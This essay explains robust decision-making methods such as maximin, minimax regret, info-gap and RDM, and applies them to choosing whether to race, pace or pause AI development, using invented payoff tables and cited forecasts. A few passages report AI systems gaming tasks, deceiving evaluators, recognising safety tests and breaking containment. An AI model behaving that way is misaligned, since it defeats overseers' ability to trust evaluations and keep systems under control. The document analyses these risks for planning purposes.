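# Robust strategy choice for AI development and governance when rivals and AI systems are unpredictable

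## The decision problem and its two unknowns

Robust planning is a way of choosing a course of action when nobody can predict the future with much confidence. It looks for a plan that does acceptably in a great many futures, including some that may seem improbable, whereas ordinary planning looks for the plan that does best in the most likely future. Analysts at RAND, the American policy research organisation that developed one of the main methods, use robust planning for water supply, energy and coastal protection.

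Companies and governments have to decide how fast to build advanced AI, what to restrict and when to stop, without knowing what their rivals can do or intend, or how the AI systems will behave. A rival here is another company or state developing advanced AI whose intentions or capabilities are not fully known. Specialists take both unknowns seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks in late 2025 put dangerous capabilities and competitive pressures among the likely sources of the most severe harm over the next five years.

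### What a developer or government can do

One option is to race to develop AI capabilities as fast as possible, usually for fear that a rival will develop them first. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Trump has stressed beating China and chose voluntary screening of new models by intelligence agencies over an industry-wide mandate.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, also presents a less familiar argument for speed alongside the case for caution. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes mostly from the long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work), because states misjudge one another during it. In her view, fast development that rivals can partly observe would shorten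 that period. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the hazard, because competitors cut corners on safety and security to gain time.

Pacing means slowing or pausing development so that safety work can keep up. A developer that paces alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. It can instead pace on condition that rivals do the same, but it then needs a way to check that they have. Brundage pointed out in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already included the reverse condition, under which each company might relax its safeguards if others did.

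Restriction limits who may use a system, or what for. Companies can do this by withholding a model, and governments can do it by order. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Building resilience aims to limit the damage whatever the cause. One way would be to keep AI systems out of tightly linked infrastructure, since a fault in an isolated system has fewer places to spread.

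Waiting for more information is another option, but it may be less cautious than it sounds. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare it with delaying border closures in a pandemic. Closing borders early can work even though the decision rests on poor information, whereas by the time the information is good, the disease has already spread everywhere. If AI risks spread in the same way, strong intervention could become less effective as the evidence for it improves.

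Most real plans mix these options. Here, a strategy is a course of action, which may include planned responses to later events, so "build at full speed, but stop if a model fails this test" is a single strategy.

### Predicting first, or testing the plan first

A future is one complete set of assumptions about everything the decision-maker does not control. In one future, for example, safety is hard to achieve, the nearest rival is six months behind and racing, and tests catch bad behaviour. A robust strategy performs acceptably, by a stated measure, across a wide range of futures. The measure has to be explicit because a strategy can be robust by one measure, such as the number of deaths, and fragile by another, such as the developer's market position.

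In the commonly taught method, which its critics call "predict then act", the planner forecasts future conditions, picks the best decision for them, and then checks how sensitive that decision is to errors in the forecast. Lempert and Miro, in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, accept that this works well when uncertainties are small. They object to its use under deep uncertainty, which Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher, defines as when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how actions lead to outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so two ministers who are each sure of conflicting forecasts can still be jointly in deep uncertainty.

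Lempert's alternative reverses the order: planners start with a proposed strategy, test it against many futures, find where it fails, and revise it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present robust decision making (RDM), a computer-based procedure of this kind, as a replacement for planning around a single best-estimate future. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about what will happen may still agree that a plan fails if a rival is closer than expected, and that this weakness is worth fixing.

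### The expected-utility baseline

Any case for robust planning has to beat a strong and much older alternative. Expected-utility theory tells the decision-maker to assign a probability to each future, assign a value to each outcome, and choose the strategy with the highest probability-weighted value. For a strategy *a* and futures *s*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the future *s* given that the decision-maker adopts *a*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the value of the result. When evidence arrives, the decision-maker updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and recalculates.

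An invented case has two strategies, racing and pacing, and one unknown, whether the next generation of systems is hard to make safe. Racing yields 100 if safety is easy and 0 if it is hard, while pacing yields 80 if it is easy and 60 if it is hard. If *p* is the probability that safety is hard, the expected value of racing is 100 − 100*p* and that of pacing is 80 − 20*p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.25. An adviser who puts *p* at 0.1 should therefore recommend racing (90 against 78), and one who puts it at 0.6 should recommend pacing (68 against 40).

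The theory has three advantages. Planners can use it to check whether their disagreement matters before they argue about forecasts, since it does no harm if all their probabilities fall on the same side of 0.25. They can also use it to value waiting, which is justified only if what they might learn could change their choice. Finally, it makes explicit the judgements of probability that robust planners can overlook. Someone has to decide which futures to include in the test set, and leaving out an alien invasion, for example, already involves judging how likely it is.

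Averaging the advisers' estimates becomes a problem when they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An equally weighted average of 0.1 and 0.6 is 0.35, which favors pacing. If the optimist gets three times the weight of the pessimist, the average falls to 0.225 and racing wins by 77.5 to 75.5. The choice now depends on the weights, and the side that loses has no particular reason to accept them. Rules such as maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because they don't use probabilities, but they have drawbacks of their own.

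People also disagree about the values. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls takeover fears overblown and regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. Scher and LeCun would favour different policies even if they agreed on *p*.

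### Facts, rivals and AI systems

In the example, *p* stood for a fact that the choice does not affect. How hard it is to make a given system safe does not depend on who is deciding or what they decide. A planner can treat such a fact much as an engineer treats the strength of a riverbank, by researching it, estimating a range, and testing every strategy against the whole range.

The planner cannot compare strategies using a single probability that the rival will race, because that probability depends on what the planner does. Racing may raise it. Pacing that the rival can verify may lower it, or may tempt an opportunistic rival to speed up. Kreps draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assumes the worst and arms, and its neighbour then does the same. She thinks AI makes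 this worse, because observers can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that a state might attack because it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive capability, even if the capability is a fantasy. The planner therefore needs game theory to model what the rival believes and how it will respond.

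AI systems raise a different difficulty because their behaviour may change when someone tests them. Brundage gives the mild example of coding systems that sometimes produce what they expect a person to accept as a solution, without solving the actual problem. TVW mentions reports of models trying to deceive evaluators in controlled simulations, and of models breaking containment during testing and hacking into real companies.

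Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe systems can recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new system is unsafe, and suppose that safe systems always pass. If unsafe systems fail 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass cuts the 30% to about 8%. If unsafe systems can recognise the test and so fail only 10% of the time, a pass cuts it only to about 28%. More tests of the same sort would not help much, because the system could recognise those too. The developer needs evidence that the system cannot shape, and safeguards that still work if the test result was wrong.

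Expected-utility theory can represent all of this. It can model rivals' reactions through P(*s* | *a*) and account for unreliable tests when updating. But each addition requires more probabilities, for which there is even less data than for *p*.

### How far apart the forecasts are

One of the most studied of these questions is when powerful AI will arrive, so it is a fair test of whether people can agree on probabilities. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional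 on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The table draws on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and its August follow-up, and on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It also includes the two RAND authors' estimates for comparison.

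| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2027, if progress continues at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 |
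| Brundage, 2025 | Computers do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply | End of 2027 |
| Kreps, 2025 | AGI | 15 to 30 years away |

Some of the gap comes from definitions, since automating programming is a lower bar than outperforming nearly every office professional. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which its median expert gives 80%. The AI Futures dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the group made explicit in August. That assumption is awkward for somebody deciding whether to slow down, because the pace of development is what they are deciding.

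Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement, though. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post quoted November 2028 as Kokotajlo's August median for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the quote is accurate, his median is about two decades earlier than the forecast from the institute's panel for a roughly comparable milestone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the experts agreed.

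The dates also change quickly. Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median about a year and a half earlier. By November the group had shortened its timelines again, according to Zvi's newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he differs from the group on this.

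Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This track record is a good reason to give somewhat more weight to the faster forecasts. It is weaker evidence about 2040, or about how much harm to expect, because a forecaster can be right about the next year of progress and wrong about both.

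Estimates of harm vary even more. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gives a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and a 2% chance if it progresses slowly. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers answered 60 to 80%, while others thought the risk low. Another group said that too little is known to give any estimate, which leaves no number to put into the formula. The two surveys asked about different events, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a threshold like the 0.25 in the invented case could easily fall between them.

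Zvi concludes, without formal analysis, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when superintelligence does not come in 2027.

### What it would mean for robust planning to work

The obvious standard is whether people who planned this way ended up better off than they otherwise would have. This is also the hardest thing to show, because we can't observe the same government both with and without a forecast. Luck affects outcomes too, so a reckless developer may still avoid harm.

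A more modest standard is fewer bad surprises. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, assumes that experts and decision-makers will be surprised, so it is more useful to compare how often planners face events for which they have no prepared response. An observer can check this against the written plan, although a plan that covers every contingency vaguely would score better than it should.

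Robust planning might also help decision-makers understand where their strategy fails and what they give up by choosing it. RAND makes a similar claim for RDM, which it describes as a way to find potentially robust strategies, identify their vulnerabilities and weigh the trade-offs among them. Researchers can measure this understanding in a workshop or an experiment, but they need separate evidence to show that it leads to better outcomes.

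Finally, the method might bring wider agreement. Lempert argues that advice built on predictions can undermine trust when uncertainty is deep, and that testing plans together can repair communication among experts, officials and the public. This could matter a lot for AI, because a plan to pace development only if rivals do the same requires parties with very different forecasts to accept it. Agreement is fairly easy to observe, but it is weak evidence that a plan is good, since rivals could also all agree that they must race.

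## Decision rules that need no agreed probabilities

Planners who can't agree on probabilities may still agree on a rule for choosing a strategy. Maximin, minimax regret and satisficing use no probabilities at all. Info-gap robustness starts from a best guess and measures how wrong that guess could be before a strategy fails. Maxmin expected utility uses a set of probability distributions instead of the single one used in ordinary expected utility. These five rules can lead to different strategies, so planners also have to decide which rule to use.

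### An invented example

Suppose a developer has three options. It can race, pause alone whatever the rival does, or pace conditionally, slowing down only as long as the rival does too. The developer doesn't know whether the rival would reciprocate a slowdown or race regardless, nor whether the next system is easy or hard to make safe. This gives four possible futures. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

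| Strategy | Rival reciprocates, system easy | Rival reciprocates, system hard | Rival races, system easy | Rival races, system hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80 | 10 | 70 | 5 |
| Pause alone | 60 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Conditional pacing | 75 | 65 | 55 | 8 |

The table treats the rival's disposition as fixed before the developer chooses, whereas game-theoretic models let the rival respond to the choice.

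Conditional pacing is not the best option in any of the four futures. A developer would race if it knew that the rival would race and the system would be easy, and would pause if it knew that the system would be hard. So a planner who optimises for the most likely future will never choose conditional pacing.

### Three rules without probabilities

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, scores each strategy by its worst outcome and picks the highest score. With U(*a*, *s*) again standing for the value of strategy *a* in future *s*:

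Maximin: choose the *a* with the largest value of min over *s* of U(*a*, *s*)

The worst payoffs are 5 for racing, 10 for the pause and 8 for conditional pacing, so maximin picks the pause. To use the rule, the planner only has to rank the outcomes, not say how much better one is than another.

Minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage, scores a strategy by how far it can fall short of the best available choice:

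R(*a*, *s*) = [max over *b* of U(*b*, *s*)] − U(*a*, *s*)

Minimax regret: choose the *a* with the smallest value of max over *s* of R(*a*, *s*)

Here *b* ranges over all the available strategies. The best payoffs in the four futures are 80, 70, 70 and 10, which gives these regrets:

| Strategy | Reciprocates, easy | Reciprocates, hard | Races, easy | Races, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
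| Race | 0 | 60 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Pause alone | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Conditional pacing | 5 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 15 |

Minimax regret favors conditional pacing by a wide margin. It requires a stronger assumption than maximin does because it subtracts payoffs, so a gap of 5 points must mean the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. But it lets the planner ignore anything that affects all strategies equally. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of planning electricity generation when Britain might or might not convert home heating to hydrogen. The cost of the hydrogen network doesn't depend on how many power stations are built, so it cancels out of the regrets, whereas it would dominate a worst-case comparison. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret each year to help decide which network reinforcements to start.

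Satisficing sets a minimum standard *t* and counts the futures in which each strategy meets it:

Satisficing: choose the *a* that meets U(*a*, *s*) ≥ *t* in the most futures *s*

If the standard is 50, racing and the pause each meet it in two futures and conditional pacing meets it in three, so satisficing also picks conditional pacing. The term "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, whose satisficer examines options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that robust planning uses a different version, in which the planner compares all the options at once.

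Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to defend satisficing, which counts the futures where a strategy is good enough rather than those where it is best. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the mix wins. If someone splits the mix into two versions with different subsidies, each version may get 30%, and the tax wins with the same 40%. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, largely avoids this problem, and satisficing has the same advantage when planners compare many similar strategies.

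Expected utility gives a useful comparison. Suppose the rival races with probability one half, independently of how hard the system is, and let *q* be the probability that the system is easy. The expected values are then:

- Race: 7.5 + 67.5*q*
- Pause alone: 40
- Conditional pacing: 36.5 + 28.5*q*

Conditional pacing is best when *q* is between about 12% and 74%. Racing beats it above that range, and the pause beats it below. An expected-utility planner would therefore agree with minimax regret and satisficing here, unless they were very confident either way.

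### Starting from a best guess

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory for problems in which the planner has an estimate but no idea how wrong it is. The planner sets a minimum standard *t* and then widens the range of error around the estimate until the strategy fails to meet it:

Robustness of *a* = the largest α such that *a* yields at least *t* for every value of the unknown within α of the guess

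The rule picks the strategy with the largest α. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes this as a general standard of rational choice under severe uncertainty. It argues that people should first decide what outcome would be good enough, then look for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

In the example, suppose the developer's best guess for *q* is 80%, and it wants an expected payoff of at least 50. Racing meets this standard if *q* is at least 63%, so the guess can be up to 17 percentage points too high. Conditional pacing meets it if *q* is at least 47%, so the guess can be up to 33 points too high. The pause, with an expected payoff of 40, falls short even if the guess is right. Conditional pacing is therefore the info-gap choice, although racing has the higher expected payoff at the best guess (61.5 against 59.3).

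The result depends on the standard the developer sets. If it demands 60, conditional pacing fails at the guessed value of *q* and racing passes with a margin of only about 2 points. If it will settle for 40, the pause qualifies at every value of *q* and is the most robust choice. An ambitious developer could thus end up racing and a cautious one pausing, even though both used the same method and the same guess.

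### Using a set of probabilities

Two advisers in the earlier example put the chance that the system is hard at 10% and 60%. Instead of averaging these, the developer could keep the whole range. Maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, put on a formal footing, calculates a strategy's expected value under every probability distribution in a set *C* and keeps the lowest:

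V(*a*) = min over P in *C* of Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

The rule picks the strategy with the highest V. If *q* can be anything from 40% to 90%, and the rival still races with probability one half, the lowest expected values are 34.5 for racing, 40 for the pause and 47.9 for conditional pacing. The rule therefore picks conditional pacing, whereas using only the optimistic adviser's estimate of 90% would have led to racing.

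How cautious the rule is depends on the set *C*. If *C* contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility maximization. If *C* contains every possible distribution, the lowest expected value is the worst payoff, so the rule becomes maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the rule with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn usually don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain this. Preferring the first urn for black implies that black has less than a 50% chance in the second, and preferring it for red implies the same about red, yet the two chances must add up to 100%. If someone thinks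 the second urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls and judges each bet by its lowest expected winnings, they value either bet on that urn at $40 and either bet on the first at $50.

They also prove that a person chooses by this rule, as if maximising the lowest expected value over some set of probabilities, if and only if their preferences meet five conditions. Three are fairly standard: the person can rank all options consistently, small changes in the odds don't cause jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every future is at least as good overall. The fourth is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two gambles never thinks a mixture of them is worse, because mixing hedges. The fifth is that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome never reverses the preference between them.

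The last condition replaces a stronger one in expected-utility theory, which applies to mixtures with any third option, whether or not its payoff is guaranteed. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger condition ignores hedging. Much of the later dispute with Bayesians is about whether this objection is a good enough reason to give up the stronger condition.

### How an unchosen option can change the choice

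Suppose the government adds a fourth option, disabling the rival's data centres, with payoffs of 10, 5, 10 and 60. This option scores badly unless the rival is racing to build a system that is hard to make safe. None of the five rules selects it, but it raises the best available payoff in the fourth future from 10 to 60, which adds 50 points to every other strategy's regret there.

| Strategy | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with four options |
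|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 60 |
| Pause alone | 50 | 50 |
| Conditional pacing | 15 | 52 |
| Disable data centres | not available | 70 |

Minimax regret switches from conditional pacing to the pause, whose maximum regret is 50 against 52, although neither option's payoffs have changed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is the one chosen. As *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, a regret minimiser's choices therefore don't fit any single ranking of the options. Maximin, maxmin expected utility and satisficing with a fixed standard don't have this problem. But RDM often defines "good enough" as having low regret, which brings the problem back.

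People can also exploit this weakness to manipulate the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a strategy is the single best choice in even one future, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. In the example, an advocate of racing could propose a joint project that yields 145 if the rival reciprocates and the system is easy, and nothing otherwise. With this option added to the original three, the largest regret is 65 for racing, 70 for both conditional pacing and the joint project, and 85 for the pause. Racing becomes the minimax-regret choice without the advocate having to persuade anyone that the joint project is a good idea.

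*Maximin Safety* (2015) discusses an axiom under which adding an option can change a ranking by regret only if the new option is strictly the best in at least one future. Adding a slightly worse copy of an existing plan, for example, does not affect the ranking. Planners can therefore guard against manipulation by checking extreme claims about a new option's results most carefully.

Letting the choice depend on the menu can reasonably be defended, because regret measures missed opportunities, and those depend on which options were available. With only three options, the developer could do almost nothing about the fourth future. Adding the fourth option means it could have prevented most of the harm and might later have to explain why it didn't. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the RAND researchers behind RDM defend regret in a similar way, because leaders want strategies that will not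 look foolish in hindsight. Anderson and Zachary also describe a set of eight axioms, due to Stoye, that only minimax regret satisfies. The set includes weaker versions of the independence condition.

The defence doesn't work well for the switch in the example, though, because it is hard to see what the developer has learned that could justify it. The defence might explain why the developer should take the attack on the data centres more seriously, but the developer switches to the pause instead. Compared with conditional pacing, the pause yields 2 points more in the fourth future (10 rather than 8) and 5 more if the rival reciprocates and the system is hard, but 15 or 35 fewer in the futures where the system is easy. Conditional pacing also still beats each of the other three options when minimax regret compares them two at a time.

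Mogensen and Thorstad give two further reasons to prefer a fixed standard. First, they argue that a recommendation shouldn't depend on how planners divide up the options, which is largely arbitrary because planners can split any policy into many versions. Second, they argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If the Earth became uninhabitable and we learned that nobody could have prevented it, everyone's regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

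A planner who wants to keep using regret can compare each strategy with the median available payoff instead of the best one. Anderson and Zachary find that extreme options have less influence on this version, and in the example it picks conditional pacing both with and without the attack. Planners can also rerun the comparison with each option removed. If the chosen strategy changes, they should at least know which option is responsible and who proposed it.

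### Worst cases and neighbourhoods

The pause won under maximin because of a 2-point advantage in the worst future. If conditional pacing yielded 11 there instead of 8, it would win instead. Any such figures would be rough in practice, so a rule this sensitive to one cell of the table is hard to rely on.

Anderson and Zachary describe a general problem with maximin. If every strategy does badly in one disaster scenario, maximin ranks strategies only by their results in that scenario, even when those results barely differ. They also ran a small simulation with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. The difference is small, and real planning problems aren't random, so this is only mild evidence for minimax regret.

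Maximin is easier to defend when the worst outcomes differ a lot. If one strategy risks human extinction and another risks losing a market, many people would want to choose by comparing the worst cases. In the passage that Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, Wald called the rule generally reasonable when a probability distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Maximin therefore seems best suited to cases where planners know little about the odds and a lot about how bad each worst case would be, but AI developers often know little about either.

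Maxmin expected utility only partly solves the problem, because it scores each strategy by its expected utility under the most pessimistic distribution in the set. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine two policies that do equally well under the extreme distributions, while one does much better under the moderate ones. The rule ranks them equally. If the policy that does worse under the moderate distributions were slightly better at the pessimistic extreme, the rule would prefer it.

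The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap searches only around the best guess, even though it is meant for situations where that guess may be badly wrong. This does little harm in the example, because racing and conditional pacing both get steadily better as *q* rises. It matters more when performance is uneven, because a strategy that fails only in a small region near the guess scores lower than one that works near the guess and fails everywhere else.

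Defenders of info-gap theory reply that the starting estimate is still the best information available, so it is useful to know how much error a plan can survive. Ben-Haim adds that searching all possibilities may be pointless when they have no limit, because the worst case can always get worse. This defense is reasonable for an engineer who has measured a cracked beam and wants a safety margin. It is less convincing for AI timelines, where respected forecasters' medians are decades apart, so each would start the search from a different estimate.

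Sniedovich also disputes that the method is new. *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis* (Sniedovich, 2011) treats worst-case analysis as part of Wald's framework, and Sniedovich regards info-gap's robustness measure as a special case of maximin. In an earlier draft, Sniedovich (2008) called it puzzling that neither edition of Ben-Haim's book discusses maximin. Ben-Haim maintains that his method is satisficing because it looks for outcomes that are good enough rather than trying to make the worst one as good as possible. Both descriptions fit the formula, which takes the worst case within each range and compares it with a standard. The method's dependence on the guess matters more to a planner than its name.

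### Probability in the choice of futures

Satisficing counts the futures in which a strategy meets the standard, so it gives every future equal weight. With a standard of 60 instead of 50, all three original strategies pass in two futures and tie. If an analyst splits "rival races, system easy" into two futures with the same payoffs, one where the rival is a company and one where it is a state, racing passes in both and wins with three out of five. If the analyst instead splits "rival reciprocates, system hard", racing drops to last place. Neither split changes anything about the world, but each in effect makes one kind of future more probable by listing it twice.

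Mogensen and Thorstad trace this problem to early work on robustness. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted that their own measure was equivalent to assigning equal probabilities to all possibilities and valuing each outcome at 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. Mogensen and Thorstad think planners can answer the objection if they count probability distributions instead of futures. Exactly one future will happen, but there may be no single correct distribution, in which case a measure over distributions does not give the probability that one of them is correct. They admit that readers may not find this persuasive, and that the reply is much harder to make when planners count futures.

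Leaving out a scenario can change the result of maximin or minimax regret, although listing one twice has no effect. Anderson and Zachary show that if the decision is a set of *n* quantities that can vary continuously, and the costs are suitably well behaved, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A planner choosing only how much computing capacity to build might examine a hundred scenarios and find that just two determined the choice. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners have often replaced arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

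This objection seems largely correct, although planners now have to agree only that a future is worth including, not how likely it is. Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners choose some core scenarios, attach more extreme variants to each, and state only that a variant is less likely than its core scenario. Computer searches over many thousands of futures make the result depend less on any one analyst's short list, although someone still has to set the ranges to search.

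### The dispute with Bayesian decision theory

Bayesians think people should always have probabilities, however rough. They rely on theorems like the one published in 1954 by Savage, who also proposed minimax regret. It shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they had probabilities and were maximising expected utility. So a rule that implies no probabilities must break one of the conditions in some situation. Anderson and Zachary prove a narrower version for regret. If there are at least three options, a regret-based rule that respects the independence of irrelevant alternatives must, under mild assumptions, amount to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities.

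Bayesians can also point to the beliefs that a cautious rule seems to imply. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) uses the standard device of treating a minimax problem as a game against an opponent, "Nature", who picks the probabilities. If the game has an equilibrium, the minimax strategy also maximises expected utility under the probabilities Nature picks, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. In the original three-option example, the least favourable prior for maximin is certainty that the rival races and the system is hard, so a developer that pauses because of maximin acts as if it were sure of this.

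Lim and Park warn against reading that prior as the planner's beliefs, since it changes with the rule and with the strategies available. The prior also may not exist. Anderson and Zachary give a case with three options and three scenarios in which no set of probabilities would lead an expected-utility planner to the minimax choice. Looking for the prior is still a useful check, because planners have reason to reconsider a cautious rule's recommendation if only a very strange set of beliefs would support it.

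Learning causes a more practical difficulty. A Bayesian who plans in advance how to respond to evidence will still want to follow the plan once the evidence arrives, but a planner who uses a minimax rule may not. Lim and Park compare this to a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule, receives trial data that satisfy it, and rejects the drug anyway. A planner who instead starts with every possible probability distribution and updates each one learns nothing unless the evidence rules some future out completely. A safety test that cut a Bayesian's estimate of danger from 30% to 8% would not change this planner's beliefs at all. Lim and Park propose rules that avoid the inconsistency, but these require probabilities for what the data will show.

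The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, gives the Bayesian advice to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Mogensen and Thorstad set out the opposing worry that the best policy under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. A Bayesian can reply that the best guess should already take those other probabilities into account. But the philosopher James Joyce holds that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, even an ideally rational person should have equally incomplete opinions. On this view, anyone who gives a precise probability in such cases is claiming knowledge they don't have.

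Savage pointed out that if a planner compromises by assigning weights to the different probabilities, the weights combine them into a single probability, so the planner is a Bayesian after all. The argument over how much weight each adviser should get also returns. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the long-run effects of decisions made with robust methods have yet to appear, so results can't settle the matter at present either.

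Some comparisons don't depend on whose probabilities are right. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to prefer one option to another if its expected value is at least as high under every probability distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value across the set is at least as high as the other's. In the example, both advisers put the chance that the system is easy at 40% or more. Conditional pacing then has a higher expected value than the pause, whatever they believe about the rival, because it scores at least 15 points more when the system is easy and at most 5 points less when it is hard. The advisers can therefore drop the pause without settling their disagreement. To choose between conditional pacing and racing, they still need either a single probability or a rule such as maxmin expected utility.

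## How robust planning is carried out, and attempts to apply it to AI

The examples so far had a handful of strategies and four futures, so a planner could compare them by hand. A real decision about AI would involve dozens of unknowns, and planners would also have to devise the strategies. RAND's robust decision making (RDM) helps with both problems. Analysts test each strategy in thousands of simulated futures, score the results with rules such as minimax regret and satisficing, and then redesign the strategy to address its failures.

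RDM grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about combat simulations. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the coming campaign while the British task force was still at sea. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight, and the sceptics wondered how useful insight from an unreliable model could be. RDM's developers later argued that the models would have been useful if they had helped the British decide which forces to send, even if they couldn't predict the war.

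*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes RDM as a combination of decision analysis, assumption-based planning, scenarios and exploratory modelling. In exploratory modelling, analysts use a model to work out what would follow from a given set of assumptions. They run it under many different sets without treating any of them as the best guess. Engineers usually check a model against data until they trust it to represent the real system, but nobody can do this for an AI race that hasn't happened.

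### The procedure, step by step

Decision-makers and analysts start by framing the decision under four headings, which RAND abbreviates to XLRM: uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control (X), policy levers they can use (L), relationships that connect actions to outcomes (R), and measures of success (M). If one minister believes that a rival is three months behind and another believes it is three years behind, the range for that uncertainty covers both estimates.

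The analysts then write the relationships into a simulation and run each candidate strategy through a large sample of futures. They can rarely try every combination, since ten uncertainties with three values each give 59,049 futures. They usually sample evenly across each range, without favouring the more likely values, and throw out futures that contradict known facts. The candidates may be proposals from the public debate, an agency's existing plan, or strategies that a computer has optimised for one assumed future.

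Each run adds one line to a database, recording the assumptions, the strategy and the result. The analysts define failure in absolute terms (more than a certain number of deaths) or relative terms (regret above a certain limit), then search the database for conditions that most of the failures share. This search, called scenario discovery, produces scenarios from the test results, whereas in ordinary scenario planning people write the scenarios first and then test the plan against them.

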